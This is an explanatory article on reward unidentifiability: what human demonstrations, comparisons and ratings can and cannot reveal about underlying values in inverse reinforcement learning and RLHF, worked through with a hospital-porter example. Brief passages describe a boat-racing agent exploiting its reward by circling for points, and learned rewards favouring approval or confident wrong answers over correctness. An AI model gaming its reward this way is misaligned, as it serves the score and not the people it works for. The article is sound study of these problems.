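# Reward unidentifiability: what feedback can and cannot reveal about the values behind it

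## Rewards, feedback and what it means to identify one from the other

Reward unidentifiability means that evidence about a person's choices does not settle what that person values. Two accounts of someone's values can predict exactly the same choices, in which case observing more choices of the same kind will not show which account is right. Economists, who infer tastes from purchases, have long faced this problem. It has become a practical problem in artificial intelligence because developers now train chatbots and other systems on human ratings. They fit a numerical score to the ratings, then adjust the system until its output scores well. If several scores fit the ratings equally well, something other than the ratings determines which one is used.

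### One errand, two corridors

Most of the theory uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A *reward function* gives each state or step a number for how much it is worth. Suppose a hospital porter has to take a tray of blood samples from the laboratory to a ward, either by a short corridor with a freshly mopped floor or by a long, dry one. Each step across the wet floor is worth −4, because a fall would ruin the samples. Each step along a dry corridor is worth −1 for the effort, and the last step, which delivers the tray, is worth +10.

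The *return* of a journey is the total reward along it. Later rewards often count for a little less, and here each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ of 0.9.

| Route | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, wet | −4 | +10 | | −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5.0 |
| Long, dry | −1 | −1 | +10 | −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2 |

The long corridor delays the delivery but still gives a return 1.2 higher. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each state. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return, which here means taking the long corridor.

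*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) gives the general version. It assumes finitely many states and actions, and the outcome of an action may be random. The reward R(s, a, s′) may depend on the state before the action, the action itself and the state after it. The return of a sequence of states and actions is G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, and a policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

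The probabilities are there partly because people don't always take the better option. This is usually modelled as *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the probability of choosing the better option grows with the difference in value. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × value), where a higher β means the person chooses the better option more reliably. With β = 1, the odds in favour of the long corridor are e^1.2 to 1, or about 3.3 to 1, so the porter takes it on roughly 77 days out of 100.

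### Working backwards from behaviour

So far we have started with a reward function and looked at the behaviour it produces, but often nobody can write the reward function down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Its reward must be some function of its sensor readings, and a simple function tends to produce behaviour that scores well but leaves the owner unsatisfied.

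Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations instead. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that learning a reward function is better than copying the person when the machine must outperform them, work in a new environment or be open to inspection. The porter's errand gives an example of a new environment. Once the floor dries, the short corridor has a return of −1 + 9 = 8 and becomes the better route. A robot that had learned the rewards would switch to it, while one that had learned "take the long corridor" would not.

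To infer the porter's reward function, the observer needs a map of the building, a record of what the porter did, and a *planner*, an assumed rule, rational or not, that turns a reward function into behaviour. The observer then looks for reward functions that this planner would have turned into the record. Suppose the porter always takes the long corridor, the observer assumes optimal planning, and the only unknown is the penalty w for the wet floor. The short route has a return of 9 − w and the long one 6.2, so w must be at least 2.8, but the record sets no upper limit on it.

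That range is a small case of what Ng and Russell call degeneracy, in which many different reward functions would each make the observed behaviour the best available. It arises even though this porter never makes a mistake. Ng and Russell suggested a heuristic of preferring the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. Applied to the porter without further limits, this heuristic favours the heaviest penalty the observer will allow, which nothing in the porter's behaviour supports. Later methods mostly replaced the assumption of optimal planning with Boltzmann rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the ambiguity gets worse if the observer doesn't know how rationally the porter plans.

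### Working backwards from comparisons

Demonstrations require someone who can do the task, and few people can demonstrate how to steer a robot with many joints and a body unlike their own. But people can often recognise good movement. Christiano and colleagues therefore showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. For each pair, the person chose the better clip, called them equal, or declined to compare them. One neural network learned a reward function from these judgements while another learned a policy that earned high reward under it, and people then compared new clips of that policy. Contractors typically answered a query in three to five seconds. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which the researchers initially had no reward function.

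A person whose choices or scores serve as training data is a *rater*. To get from a rater's choices to numbers, the method needs an assumption about how raters choose, and the standard one is Boltzmann rationality again. For two courses of events x and y,

P(x preferred to y) = σ(β(G(x) − G(y))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. The function σ turns any difference into a probability. The porter's two journeys differ in return by 1.2, so with β = 1 a rater who watches both prefers the long route with probability σ(1.2) = 0.77. With β = 3 the probability is 0.97, and with β = 0 it is 0.5. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. A difference of 1.2 corresponds to about 208 Elo points.

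Fitting uses the same formula to infer the reward function from the raters' choices. The program starts with a guess at the reward function, computes the probability of each choice the raters made, and adds minus the logarithm of that probability to a total penalty. If the model gives the long route a probability of 0.77, a rater who picks it adds 0.26 to the total and a rater who picks the short route adds 1.46. The program then changes the reward function to reduce the total. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes when one clip is plainly better. This assumption lowers the 0.77 to 0.74 and caps the probability at 0.95, however large the difference in reward.

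Developers of language models use the same step. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on answers that people wrote. They then collect comparisons of pairs of the model's answers and fit a reward model to them. The reward model is typically a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single score. Last, they train the fine-tuned model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

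*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) still describes the Bradley–Terry assumption as both standard in RLHF and limiting. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats it as a local approximation to a complicated process, useful because it yields a simple quantity to minimise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the reward model approximates the preferences people express, while the true reward remains unobserved.

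### What unlimited data would settle

An inferred reward function can be wrong because there was too little data, because the fitting procedure failed, or because even unlimited data would not have determined the correct one. People confuse these three problems, which have different remedies.

The familiar problem is too little data. If ten raters compare the porter's journeys, the estimate of the 1.2 gap has a standard error of about 0.75, so the short route could look better by chance. With ten thousand raters, the standard error falls to about 0.02.

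A fitting procedure can fail even with plenty of data, for instance when a network memorises the comparisons it has seen and predicts new ones badly. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues held back more than a third of the comparisons from each network and adjusted the training until the error on the held-back comparisons was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the error on the ones used for training.

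Now suppose that both problems are gone and the observer knows the exact probability with which raters prefer each journey. With β fixed at 1, the gap in return is exactly 1.2. But returns of 6.2 and 5.0 give that gap, and so do 106.2 and 105.0. More comparisons of the two journeys wouldn't rule out either pair. Something is *identifiable* when unlimited data, together with stated assumptions, fix it, so here the gap is identifiable but the level isn't. The *ambiguity* is the set of reward or return functions that would all have produced the same data.

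The distinction comes from econometrics. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, credits Philip Wright with first recognising the textbook case in 1915, when he pointed out that an apparently upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve traced out by shifts in demand. More prices and quantities from the same market would only have given a more precise estimate of the supply curve. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, makes the general point that larger samples sharpen the inferences researchers can already make, but new kinds of inference require either new knowledge or a different sort of data.

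Assumptions are therefore part of the definition of identification. Lewbel insists that identification always requires a model, even in a pure experiment. The gap of 1.2, for example, was identifiable only because β was fixed in advance. Weaker assumptions often narrow the answer only to a range, such as the porter's penalty of at least 2.8. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), Manski defends reporting such ranges over the habit of adding assumptions until a single answer remains.

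What feedback can identify also depends on which items the raters compare. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strongly people prefer one answer to another, restates the classical result that, for a fixed list of items, the Bradley–Terry model identifies their values up to one added constant if chains of comparisons link them all. If raters compare corridor journeys only with each other, and lift journeys only with each other, each group has its own unknown constant, and the data don't show how the two kinds of journey rank against each other. In RLHF, nearly every item is a new pair of prompt and answer, so *ResponseRank* concludes that learned scores are comparable only where similar training comparisons connect them.

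Some ambiguity is harmless. The porter takes the same corridor whether the two returns are 6.2 and 5.0 or 106.2 and 105.0. Skalse and colleagues count ambiguity as a problem for a given use when two reward functions that fit the data would lead to different results in that use.

### Goodness and approval

The difference between an answer being good and a rater thinking it is good can matter a great deal. *Goodness* here means the worth of what actually happened, judged by the standard the rater means to apply, whether or not that standard is morally right. *Approval* is the score the rater gives based on what they see and believe.

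Liu and colleagues reproduce a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking recent sources. The person preferred the second answer, which was correct but also longer and more careful-sounding. A reward function that scores correctness and one that scores sounding well informed both predict this choice.

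If the names are swapped, so that the careful paragraph gives Zuma, goodness favours the bare reply. A rater who follows South African politics will favour it too, but one who doesn't may well pick the paragraph, and then approval no longer matches goodness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a labeller may reward confidence in a wrong answer, but it gives no measurements of this.

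Goodness and approval probably agree on most training examples. Raters are trying to apply the standard, and for everyday questions they can, because they know the answer, can look it up, or can see that the summary leaves out half the article. A fault that the rater notices lowers both goodness and approval. This argument is based on how ratings are made, not on a measured rate of agreement, and it weakens as the work gets harder to check.

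Suppose goodness and approval agree on 970 of a thousand comparisons. Only the other thirty can help tell the two apart, and on those the labels match approval, because a rater's choice records approval. A reward function for approval therefore fits all thousand, while one for goodness fits 970 and has to be combined with a *rater model*, an assumed account of how a rater's values and beliefs produce their choices, to explain the other thirty as mistakes. Assuming thirty mistakes is reasonable, since the allowance for random answers that Christiano and colleagues built in already implies about fifty wrong labels in a thousand. If all thirty wrong labels favoured fluent answers, that would rule out random slips, but it would not show whether a taste for fluency is one of the raters' values or an error in applying them.

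When two models agree wherever there are data but differ elsewhere, Manski sees only two ways to choose between them: judging which is more plausible or collecting new data where they differ. New ratings collected from the same raters in the same way would again be records of approval. This leaves open how to choose between two targets that both fit the ratings, each with its own account of the raters.

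## What perfectly rational choices leave open

Suppose the porter never makes a mistake, and an observer can watch him for as long as they like. Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that his behavior will always be consistent with a reward of zero for every step, because then no route is better than any other and whatever he does is optimal. Moving him to another building doesn't rule this out. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that someone indifferent to every outcome may behave in any way, including exactly like someone who cares about the samples, through any number of experiments.

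The explanation that nothing matters to the porter is silly, and a mild assumption rules it out. Skalse and colleagues assume that a demonstrator with several equally good actions sometimes takes each of them. A porter who cared about nothing would then sometimes cross the wet floor, but this porter never does. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, complain that the constant-reward example has given people the false impression that rewards are never identifiable. If people choose with Boltzmann-like noise, a constant reward no longer fits every behaviour.

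If the task never ends, any other constant works as well as zero. Adding the same amount to the reward at every step also doesn't change which choices are best, because it shifts every return equally. With γ = 0.9, for example, an extra −2 per step lowers every return by 20. But the porter's errand does end, and the wet route is one step shorter than the other. An extra −2 per step lowers the return from 5.0 to 1.2 on the wet route and from 6.2 to 0.78 on the longer one, so he should now cross the wet floor.

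### Credit for getting halfway

A subtler ambiguity remains even if the observer insists that something is at stake. Ng, Harada and Russell described it in 1999 under the name *potential shaping*. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, with zero for any state where the task ends. Then replace the reward function R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The modified reward adds a state's potential, discounted by one step, when the agent enters the state, and subtracts the potential when the agent leaves. For example, suppose a task has two steps with rewards of 0 and 10, and γ = 0.9. The middle state has a potential of 5, and the start and end states have a potential of 0.

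| Version | Step 1 | Step 2 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Reshaped | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = 5 | 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 |

The returns agree because the charge of 5 for leaving the middle state comes one step later, so it counts for 4.5 and cancels the credit for entering. On a longer journey the same thing happens at every state along the way. After n steps only the two ends are left:

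G′ = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The potential is zero at the end of a journey, and if the journey never ends, γⁿ shrinks the potential's contribution to zero. The total reward of every journey from the same start therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the best journey stays the best. The cancellation doesn't depend on where actions lead, so it works in every environment with the same discount factor.

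The two versions describe the person quite differently. In the original, the person cares only about finishing, while in the reshaped version half of the return comes from reaching the middle. Someone who read the learned reward function to find out what the person values for its own sake could easily be misled. A robot that only had to do the task would do it equally well with either version.

In a single known environment, perfect choices fit an even wider range of reward functions, and Skalse and colleagues give a recipe for constructing all of them. Each state s can be assigned any number Ψ(s) as its value. For each best action, the reward must make the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state equal Ψ(s). For every other action, that sum must be smaller than Ψ(s), by any amount. For the porter, this gives the familiar lower bound of 2.8 on the wet-floor penalty.

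### When ambiguity is harmless

Whether any of this matters depends on what the reward function is for. Skalse and colleagues treat a source of data as a function f, which takes a reward function and returns the data that a person with that reward function would produce. Reward functions that give the same data form a group, and unlimited data can narrow the search to one group but no further. A use of the reward function is also a function, g. If the use is finding the best route, g returns the route, and its groups consist of reward functions that give the same one. The ambiguity is harmless when

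f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂),

which means that every group formed by the data lies wholly inside a group formed by the use.

Suppose the wet-floor penalty could be 3, 4 or 5. The long, dry corridor is best under all three, so a record of perfect choices can't distinguish between them. This ambiguity is harmless for a robot that carries trays through the same building, since it would take the long corridor whichever penalty is correct. But suppose builders add a detour that lengthens the dry route by one step and cuts its return to 4.58. The wet route returns 6, 5 or 4, depending on the penalty. The robot should now cross the wet floor if the penalty is 3 or 4 and take the dry route if it is 5, so the old record no longer determines which route is best.

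The framework also implies that cleverer processing of the data can't help, because anything an observer computes from the data is at least as ambiguous as the data themselves. Combining two sources can help when each distinguishes some reward functions that the other doesn't, but Skalse and colleagues find that most common sources have similar ambiguities as long as the environment stays the same.

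### What different kinds of data leave open

When an action can have more than one outcome, choices leave another aspect of the reward undetermined. Someone who maximises expected return responds only to an action's average reward, so the reward can be shifted between possible outcomes as long as the average stays the same. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution, after their symbol for the next state. Suppose the porter slips on one wet crossing in ten, then gets up and carries on. A reward of −4 for every crossing explains his behaviour. So does 0 for a clean crossing and −40 for a slip, which also averages −4. So does −5 for a clean crossing and +5 for a slip, which has the same average but implies that he enjoys slipping.

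Skalse and colleagues work out what unlimited data of several kinds would leave open, apart from rewards on steps that can never occur:

| Data | Still open |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by someone who always takes a best action | Every change that keeps the same actions best |
| Boltzmann-rational demonstrations | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories | At least an added constant and the scale of the return |
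| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of whole trajectories | An added constant in the return |

An observer learns from a perfect demonstrator which actions are best, but not by how much. A Boltzmann-rational porter's choices also show how much better one action is than another. If β is fixed at 1 and he takes the long corridor on 77 days out of 100, the gap in value is 1.2. If the other rewards are also known, the wet-floor penalty must be exactly 4.

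Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, arrive at the shaping ambiguity from a different direction. They study a person who earns a small bonus for keeping their choices random, with weight λ. The result is a Boltzmann-like policy in which 1/λ plays the part of β. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward function

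f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

produces exactly that policy, with v as the value of each state. A count of unknowns makes this less surprising. A building with 50 junctions and three exits from each has 150 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 100 independent numbers, because the probabilities at each junction add up to one. The missing 50 are the values v, one per junction.

Setting v to zero everywhere gives a reward function for someone who thinks no further than the next step. The same behaviour therefore fits a porter who plans his whole route and a porter who likes some corridors more than others. Cao and colleagues consider this the fundamental difficulty of inverse reinforcement learning, because a choice depends on both the immediate reward and the value of where it leads.

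Comparisons of whole trajectories avoid redistribution because the rater sees which outcome happened. A rater who watches one journey with a slip and another without can show which is better. But if the rater never errs, the comparisons reveal only an order, and how much that order narrows down the rewards depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues give an example at each extreme. In the first, someone can repeat either of two actions, worth 1 and 1.9, with γ = 0.9. Doing the lesser action twice returns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, the same as doing the better one once, so a rater who calls these equal reveals the ratio of the two rewards. In the second, only one step ever earns anything, and any positive reward for that step gives the same order.

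When outcomes are random, knowing how someone ranks them may not be enough to choose between actions. For example, the porter might have to choose between the stairs and a lift that gets him to the ward quickly half the time and otherwise sticks until the samples spoil. A quick ride returns 10 and a stuck one 0, while the stairs return 4 under one reward function and 6 under another. Both reward functions rank the quick lift first, the stairs second and the stuck lift last. But the lift has an expected return of 5, so he should take it if the stairs return 4 and avoid it if they return 6. Asking raters to compare gambles would settle this, since preferences between gambles determine the return up to scale and an added constant.

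### Why mistakes help

Boltzmann-rational comparisons settle it without gambles. The theorem is short enough to prove here.

*If a rater sees all of every trajectory and chooses Boltzmann-rationally with a known β, unlimited comparisons fix the return up to one added constant.*

Let p be the probability that the rater prefers x to y. Rearranging p = σ(β(G(x) − G(y))) gives

G(x) − G(y) = (1/β) log(p/(1 − p)),

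so comparing every trajectory x with one reference trajectory y gives every return except for the unknown G(y). Adding a constant to every return changes no probability, so G(y) stays unknown.

For rewards on single steps, the leftover constant corresponds to potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state. Rewards on steps that no trajectory reaches also remain undetermined. Skalse and colleagues show that comparing fragments of trajectories would remove even the shaping, if raters could compare a single step with an empty fragment, in which nothing happens. With β = 1, a rater would choose a step worth −4 over the empty fragment about 1.8% of the time, and we could recover the −4 from that frequency. It is hard to imagine a rater making this comparison in practice. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when fragments have a minimum length.

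A rater who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who doesn't when the mistakes become less frequent as the gap between the options grows. An error-free rater always prefers a return of 6.2 to one of 5.0, and always prefers 5.1 to 5.0 as well. A Boltzmann-rational rater with β = 1 prefers the 6.2 about 77% of the time and the 5.1 about 52% of the time, so the frequency of mistakes measures the gap. A rater who picks the better option 95% of the time whatever the gap reveals only the order of the options. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise, and many other kinds of noise would not reveal the size of the gaps.

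For training on ratings, this is close to the best result the theory offers. The added constant does not change which option is best, even when the options are gambles. Chatbot raters usually compare answers to the same prompt, which leaves a separate constant for each prompt, but this does not matter because the model only chooses between answers to the same prompt. So if a reward model fitted perfectly to unlimited comparisons still ranks answers wrongly, one of the theorem's conditions has failed. Either the raters did not see everything that mattered, or they did not choose in the way the formula assumes.

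### Using the reward somewhere else

Redistribution can change behaviour in a new environment. Suppose someone waxes the floor, so that the porter now slips on half of his crossings. If a clean crossing is worth 0 and a slip −40, the wet step now averages −20 and he should avoid it. If a clean crossing is worth −5 and a slip +5, the step averages 0. The wet route then returns 9, against 6.2 for the alternative, so a robot with that reward function would cross the waxed floor. Both reward functions gave the same behaviour before the waxing.

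Skalse and colleagues prove that the damage has no limit. Wherever an action's outcome probabilities differ between the old and the new environment, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action any average reward whatever in the new one. For the wet floor, the rewards x for a clean crossing and y for a slip have to satisfy

0.9x + 0.1y = −4 (the old floor) and 0.5x + 0.5y = L (the waxed floor).

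These equations have a solution for every L. For example, if the average on the waxed floor is +100, then x = −30 and y = 230. The general proof works the same way, because two different lists of probabilities always give two independent equations.

Nobody would propose a reward of 230 for falling over, but the theorem is about which rewards the data rule out. A learning program biased toward simple rewards might never select such a reward. In that case, the bias would keep the robot off the wax, rather than anything learned from the porter's behaviour.

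The theorem also applies only to data that leave redistribution open, which includes every kind of demonstration discussed here. Comparisons of fully seen trajectories don't leave it open, so comparisons by a rater who had watched both clean crossings and slips would already have ruled out the man who enjoys falling. The problem returns for comparisons only if the new environment makes something possible that was impossible before, for example if nobody could slip on the old floor and so no rater ever judged a slip.

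The result also depends on letting the reward vary with the outcome of an action. Many papers define the reward as a function of the state and action alone, which rules out redistribution by definition. Skalse and colleagues point out that this is often a formality when specifying a task, but a real assumption about the person when inferring a reward from data.

### Watching the same person in several places

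If behaviour in one environment doesn't determine the reward, an obvious remedy is to observe behaviour in more environments. Amin and Singh separate two reasons why a reward function can be unidentifiable. *Representational* unidentifiability comes from the choice of units and zero point, and from cases like the porter with nothing at stake. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour in every environment as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which are the same rewards shifted and rescaled. (The shift doesn't affect behaviour because their tasks never end.) *Experimental* unidentifiability arises when two reward functions can't be told apart in the observed environment but would lead to different behaviour in another.

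In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Its paths fit the possibility that only x is rewarding, but also the possibility that another square, y, is worth a little as well. Moving the walls shows that y does matter, and in another maze the agent goes to y instead when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four.

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will can remove all experimental unidentifiability. The experimenter first pairs off the states and lets the agent either stay in one or move to the other. Each round halves the candidates for the best state, and the same procedure finds the worst. Then, for every remaining state, the agent chooses either to stay there or to take a gamble that leads to the best state or the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which shows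 where the state lies between the two extremes. All the states can be tested at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. By my calculation, measuring 1,000 states to within a thousandth of the full range takes about 30 experiments.

Amin and Singh admit that few experimenters have that much control. They also simulated an experimenter who could only add walls to a 10 × 10 maze, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They inferred the rewards from one maze at a time, using 100 random mazes and ten settings of Ng and Russell's heuristic for choosing among the rewards that fit. Even the best combination of maze and setting got some square wrong by more than 5. When the experimenter can use a series of mazes, they propose always picking the maze guaranteed to rule out the most remaining reward functions, and they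 prove that this needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) extend the approach to learning rewards that carry over to new tasks. They note that letting the person actively help the machine, as some proposals do, doesn't remove the ambiguity if there is still only one task.

With noisy choices, policies from two environments are typically enough to determine the reward up to an added constant. Cao and colleagues consider two people who share a reward function but differ in their discount factors or in where their actions lead. The result holds if the actions have varied enough effects. The scale of the reward is identifiable because the amount of noise is known.

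The reshaped task from earlier shows how a second discount factor helps. Suppose the person can either take 6 at the start and stop, or carry on through both steps. With γ = 0.9, carrying on returns 9 in both versions, so the person carries on. With γ = 0.5, it returns 5 in the original version and 4.5 + 2.5 = 7 in the reshaped one, so the person would take the 6 only if they had the original rewards. The returns differ because the credit and the charge cancel only at γ = 0.9, the discount factor that the shaping was built for.

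A second set of transitions is a less reliable remedy than the theorem suggests, because Cao and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the state and action. If it can also depend on the outcome, potential shaping has no effect on choices in any environment with the same discount factor. A second discount factor would still reveal the shaping, but it would not reveal redistribution if the environment stayed the same.

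The assumption that two people share a reward function is also a strong one. The data refute it if the equations for the two people have no common solution, but a common solution doesn't prove that they want the same things. If the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) continues the work on learning from several people.

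A deadline can provide some of the same information as a second environment, since the same person faces a shorter future as it approaches. Kim and colleagues study people with a fixed number of steps to go. They call a reward *weakly identifiable* if behaviour determines the person's preferences between trajectories from the same start, and *strongly identifiable* if it determines the reward of each state and action up to a constant. When outcomes are deterministic and choices are noisy in the way Cao and colleagues assume, the reward is always weakly identifiable. When outcomes are random, it may not be. In their counterexample, every action leads to every state with equal probability, and one state is worth 10 more than the rest. No action makes reaching that state more likely, so the person acts at random, as they would if all states were worth the same.

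Strong identifiability needs enough variety in the possible routes. Cao and colleagues, generalising a result of Kim and colleagues, show how it can fail without that variety. Suppose every step in a building leads from a white room to a black one or back, and γ = 0.9. Adding 0.9 to the reward for every step out of a white room and subtracting 1 for every step out of a black one doesn't change behaviour, because the changes cancel in pairs and any remainder is the same for every route of the same length. The changes no longer cancel in this way if the porter can stand still in the room where he starts. If he can also reach every room within d steps, then observing his policy with a deadline of at least d + 1 steps fixes the reward up to a constant, provided that outcomes are certain, the reward doesn't change over time and the observer knows what the final state is worth.

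Cao and colleagues also assume that the observer knows λ, the weight on randomness. An observer who didn't know λ couldn't distinguish a porter from one whose rewards and λ were both twice as large, because the two would behave identically in every building, at every discount factor and under every deadline.

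## When the person's rationality is unknown, any reward fits

In every result so far, the observer knew how the porter turned his rewards into choices. He either never erred or erred at the rates Boltzmann rationality predicts. Real people also make systematic mistakes. They eat cake while dieting, expect jobs to take less time than they do, and change what they would pay for chocolates after thinking about an irrelevant number. An observer who doesn't know which mistakes a person makes has to work out both the reward function and the planner from the behaviour they produce together.

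Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer doesn't know how rational the person is, but does know the environment and the person's whole policy π. The policy includes what the person would do in situations that never arise, so further watching would add nothing. They model the person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The planner turns R into a policy, p(R). A pair is *compatible* with π if p(R) = π, but a great many pairs are compatible with the same policy.

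### One slice of cake, five explanations

Suppose a man on a diet walks past the cakes in the supermarket but eats a slice whenever a host serves him one, and that this is his whole policy. Most people would say that he values his health but is weak-willed. The first row of the table expresses this explanation as a reward function and a planner. The other rows give four more pairs that produce exactly the same behaviour.

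| Explanation | Reward function | Planner | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-willed, fond of health | −1 for buying or eating cake, 0 for abstaining | Takes the best action, but always takes food within reach | (p, R) |
| Rational, fond of cake at parties | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | Takes the best action | (p_g, R_π) |
| Indifferent, acting by fixed habit | 0 for everything | Follows π whatever the rewards | (p_π, 0) |
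| Anti-rational, with reversed values | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | Takes the worst action | (−p_g, −R_π) |
| Anti-rational and impulsive, fond of illness | +1 for buying or eating cake, 0 for abstaining | Takes the worst action, but always takes food within reach | (−p, −R) |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the pairs in the middle three rows degenerate. The greedy planner p_g picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward function R_π gives reward for whatever the policy does, so the man who is "fond of cake" must also like leaving it in shops. If the data are ratings, his counterpart is a rater who never errs and values whatever they approve of. The planner −p treats every reward as if its sign were reversed, so −p(R) = p(−R). In the last row, the man wants to ruin his health. He acts against that goal in the shop by leaving the cake on the shelf, and at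 parties his impulse to grab food happens to serve it.

All five explanations predict his behaviour equally well, so a caterer who only needs to know how many slices to cut can ignore the difference. But a host who wants to help him needs to know which explanation is correct. If he is weak-willed, the host should keep the cake in the kitchen. If he is rational, the host should leave him alone, and if he wants to ruin his health, the host should give him more cake.

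He might also ask the host to hide the cake, or groan afterwards that he wishes he had refused it. Requests and groans are behaviour, so R_π can reward them along with everything else he does, even though we would ordinarily take both as good evidence of a weak will. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add a third kind of unidentifiability to Amin and Singh's two, and changing the environment doesn't remove it.

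### The theorem and the cost of guessing wrong

The general result takes one line to prove.

*For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.*

Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π.

The second half of the theorem is that if a planner can produce the policy, at least one reward function makes it do so. More than one reward function may fit even when the planner is known, and without any assumption about the planner, behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

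The same gap appears if the observer reasons with probabilities. To find how strongly the policy supports a reward function, the observer needs

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. The term P(p) is the probability of each planner before seeing any behaviour. Until the observer supplies it, the sum has no value.

Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem about a similar problem to show how much harm this ignorance could do. The theorem comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents whose reward signal may be wrong. In one of its examples, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets for points, while losing every race. The paper measures performance by *regret*, how much less true reward an agent earns than it would have earned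 by acting optimally.

The dieter's host illustrates the proof. Suppose serving cake is worth 1 and hiding it −1, or else the reverse, and the host has no idea which. If the host serves cake with probability q, the expected regret is 2(1 − q) in the first case and 2q in the second. Tossing a fair coin (q = 1/2) makes both equal to 1, which is half the regret of being certain and wrong. Any other value of q raises the expected regret above 1 in one of the two cases.

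The general proof pairs every reward function with its reverse in this way. Whatever an agent gains under one, it loses under the other, so its two regrets add up to the full gap between the best and the worst possible performance. At least one of them must be half the gap or more. Hence, for any policy π that a machine might follow,

max over R of regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × the largest regret that any policy has under any reward function.

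Armstrong and Mindermann's introduction describes the potential regret as near-maximal, but their theorem guarantees only half the maximum. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a related result with the same fraction. If only one of two states is valuable and an agent doesn't know which, it can do no better in the worst case than alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable value.

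Worst cases matter less if they are very unlikely. A host who thinks there is one chance in a million that the man wants to be ill can hide the cake and expect to do well. Everitt and colleagues don't find their result surprising, because if every kind of corruption is possible, the observed reward has no connection with the true one. Similarly, the bound in the dieter's case matters in practice only if nothing makes some planners more plausible than others.

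### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Scientists often face this problem and usually get around it by preferring simple explanations. Every sunrise so far fits both the hypothesis that the sun will always rise and the hypothesis that it will stop next March, but the second adds an exception that no evidence supports. One might hope that the bizarre explanations of the dieter's behavior are also more complicated than the sensible one.

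Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. A simplicity prior gives less weight to hypotheses with longer programs, usually halving the weight for each extra bit.

The degenerate pairs are about as short as any compatible pair can be. Running a compatible pair's planner on its reward function produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy. Turning the policy into a degenerate pair takes only a few lines of code. For the habit explanation, the code ignores the reward function and runs the policy. For the rational explanation, it gives a reward of 1 to any action that matches the policy, then loops through the actions and picks the one with the highest reward. The anti-rational pair uses the same code as the rational one, with two minus signs added.

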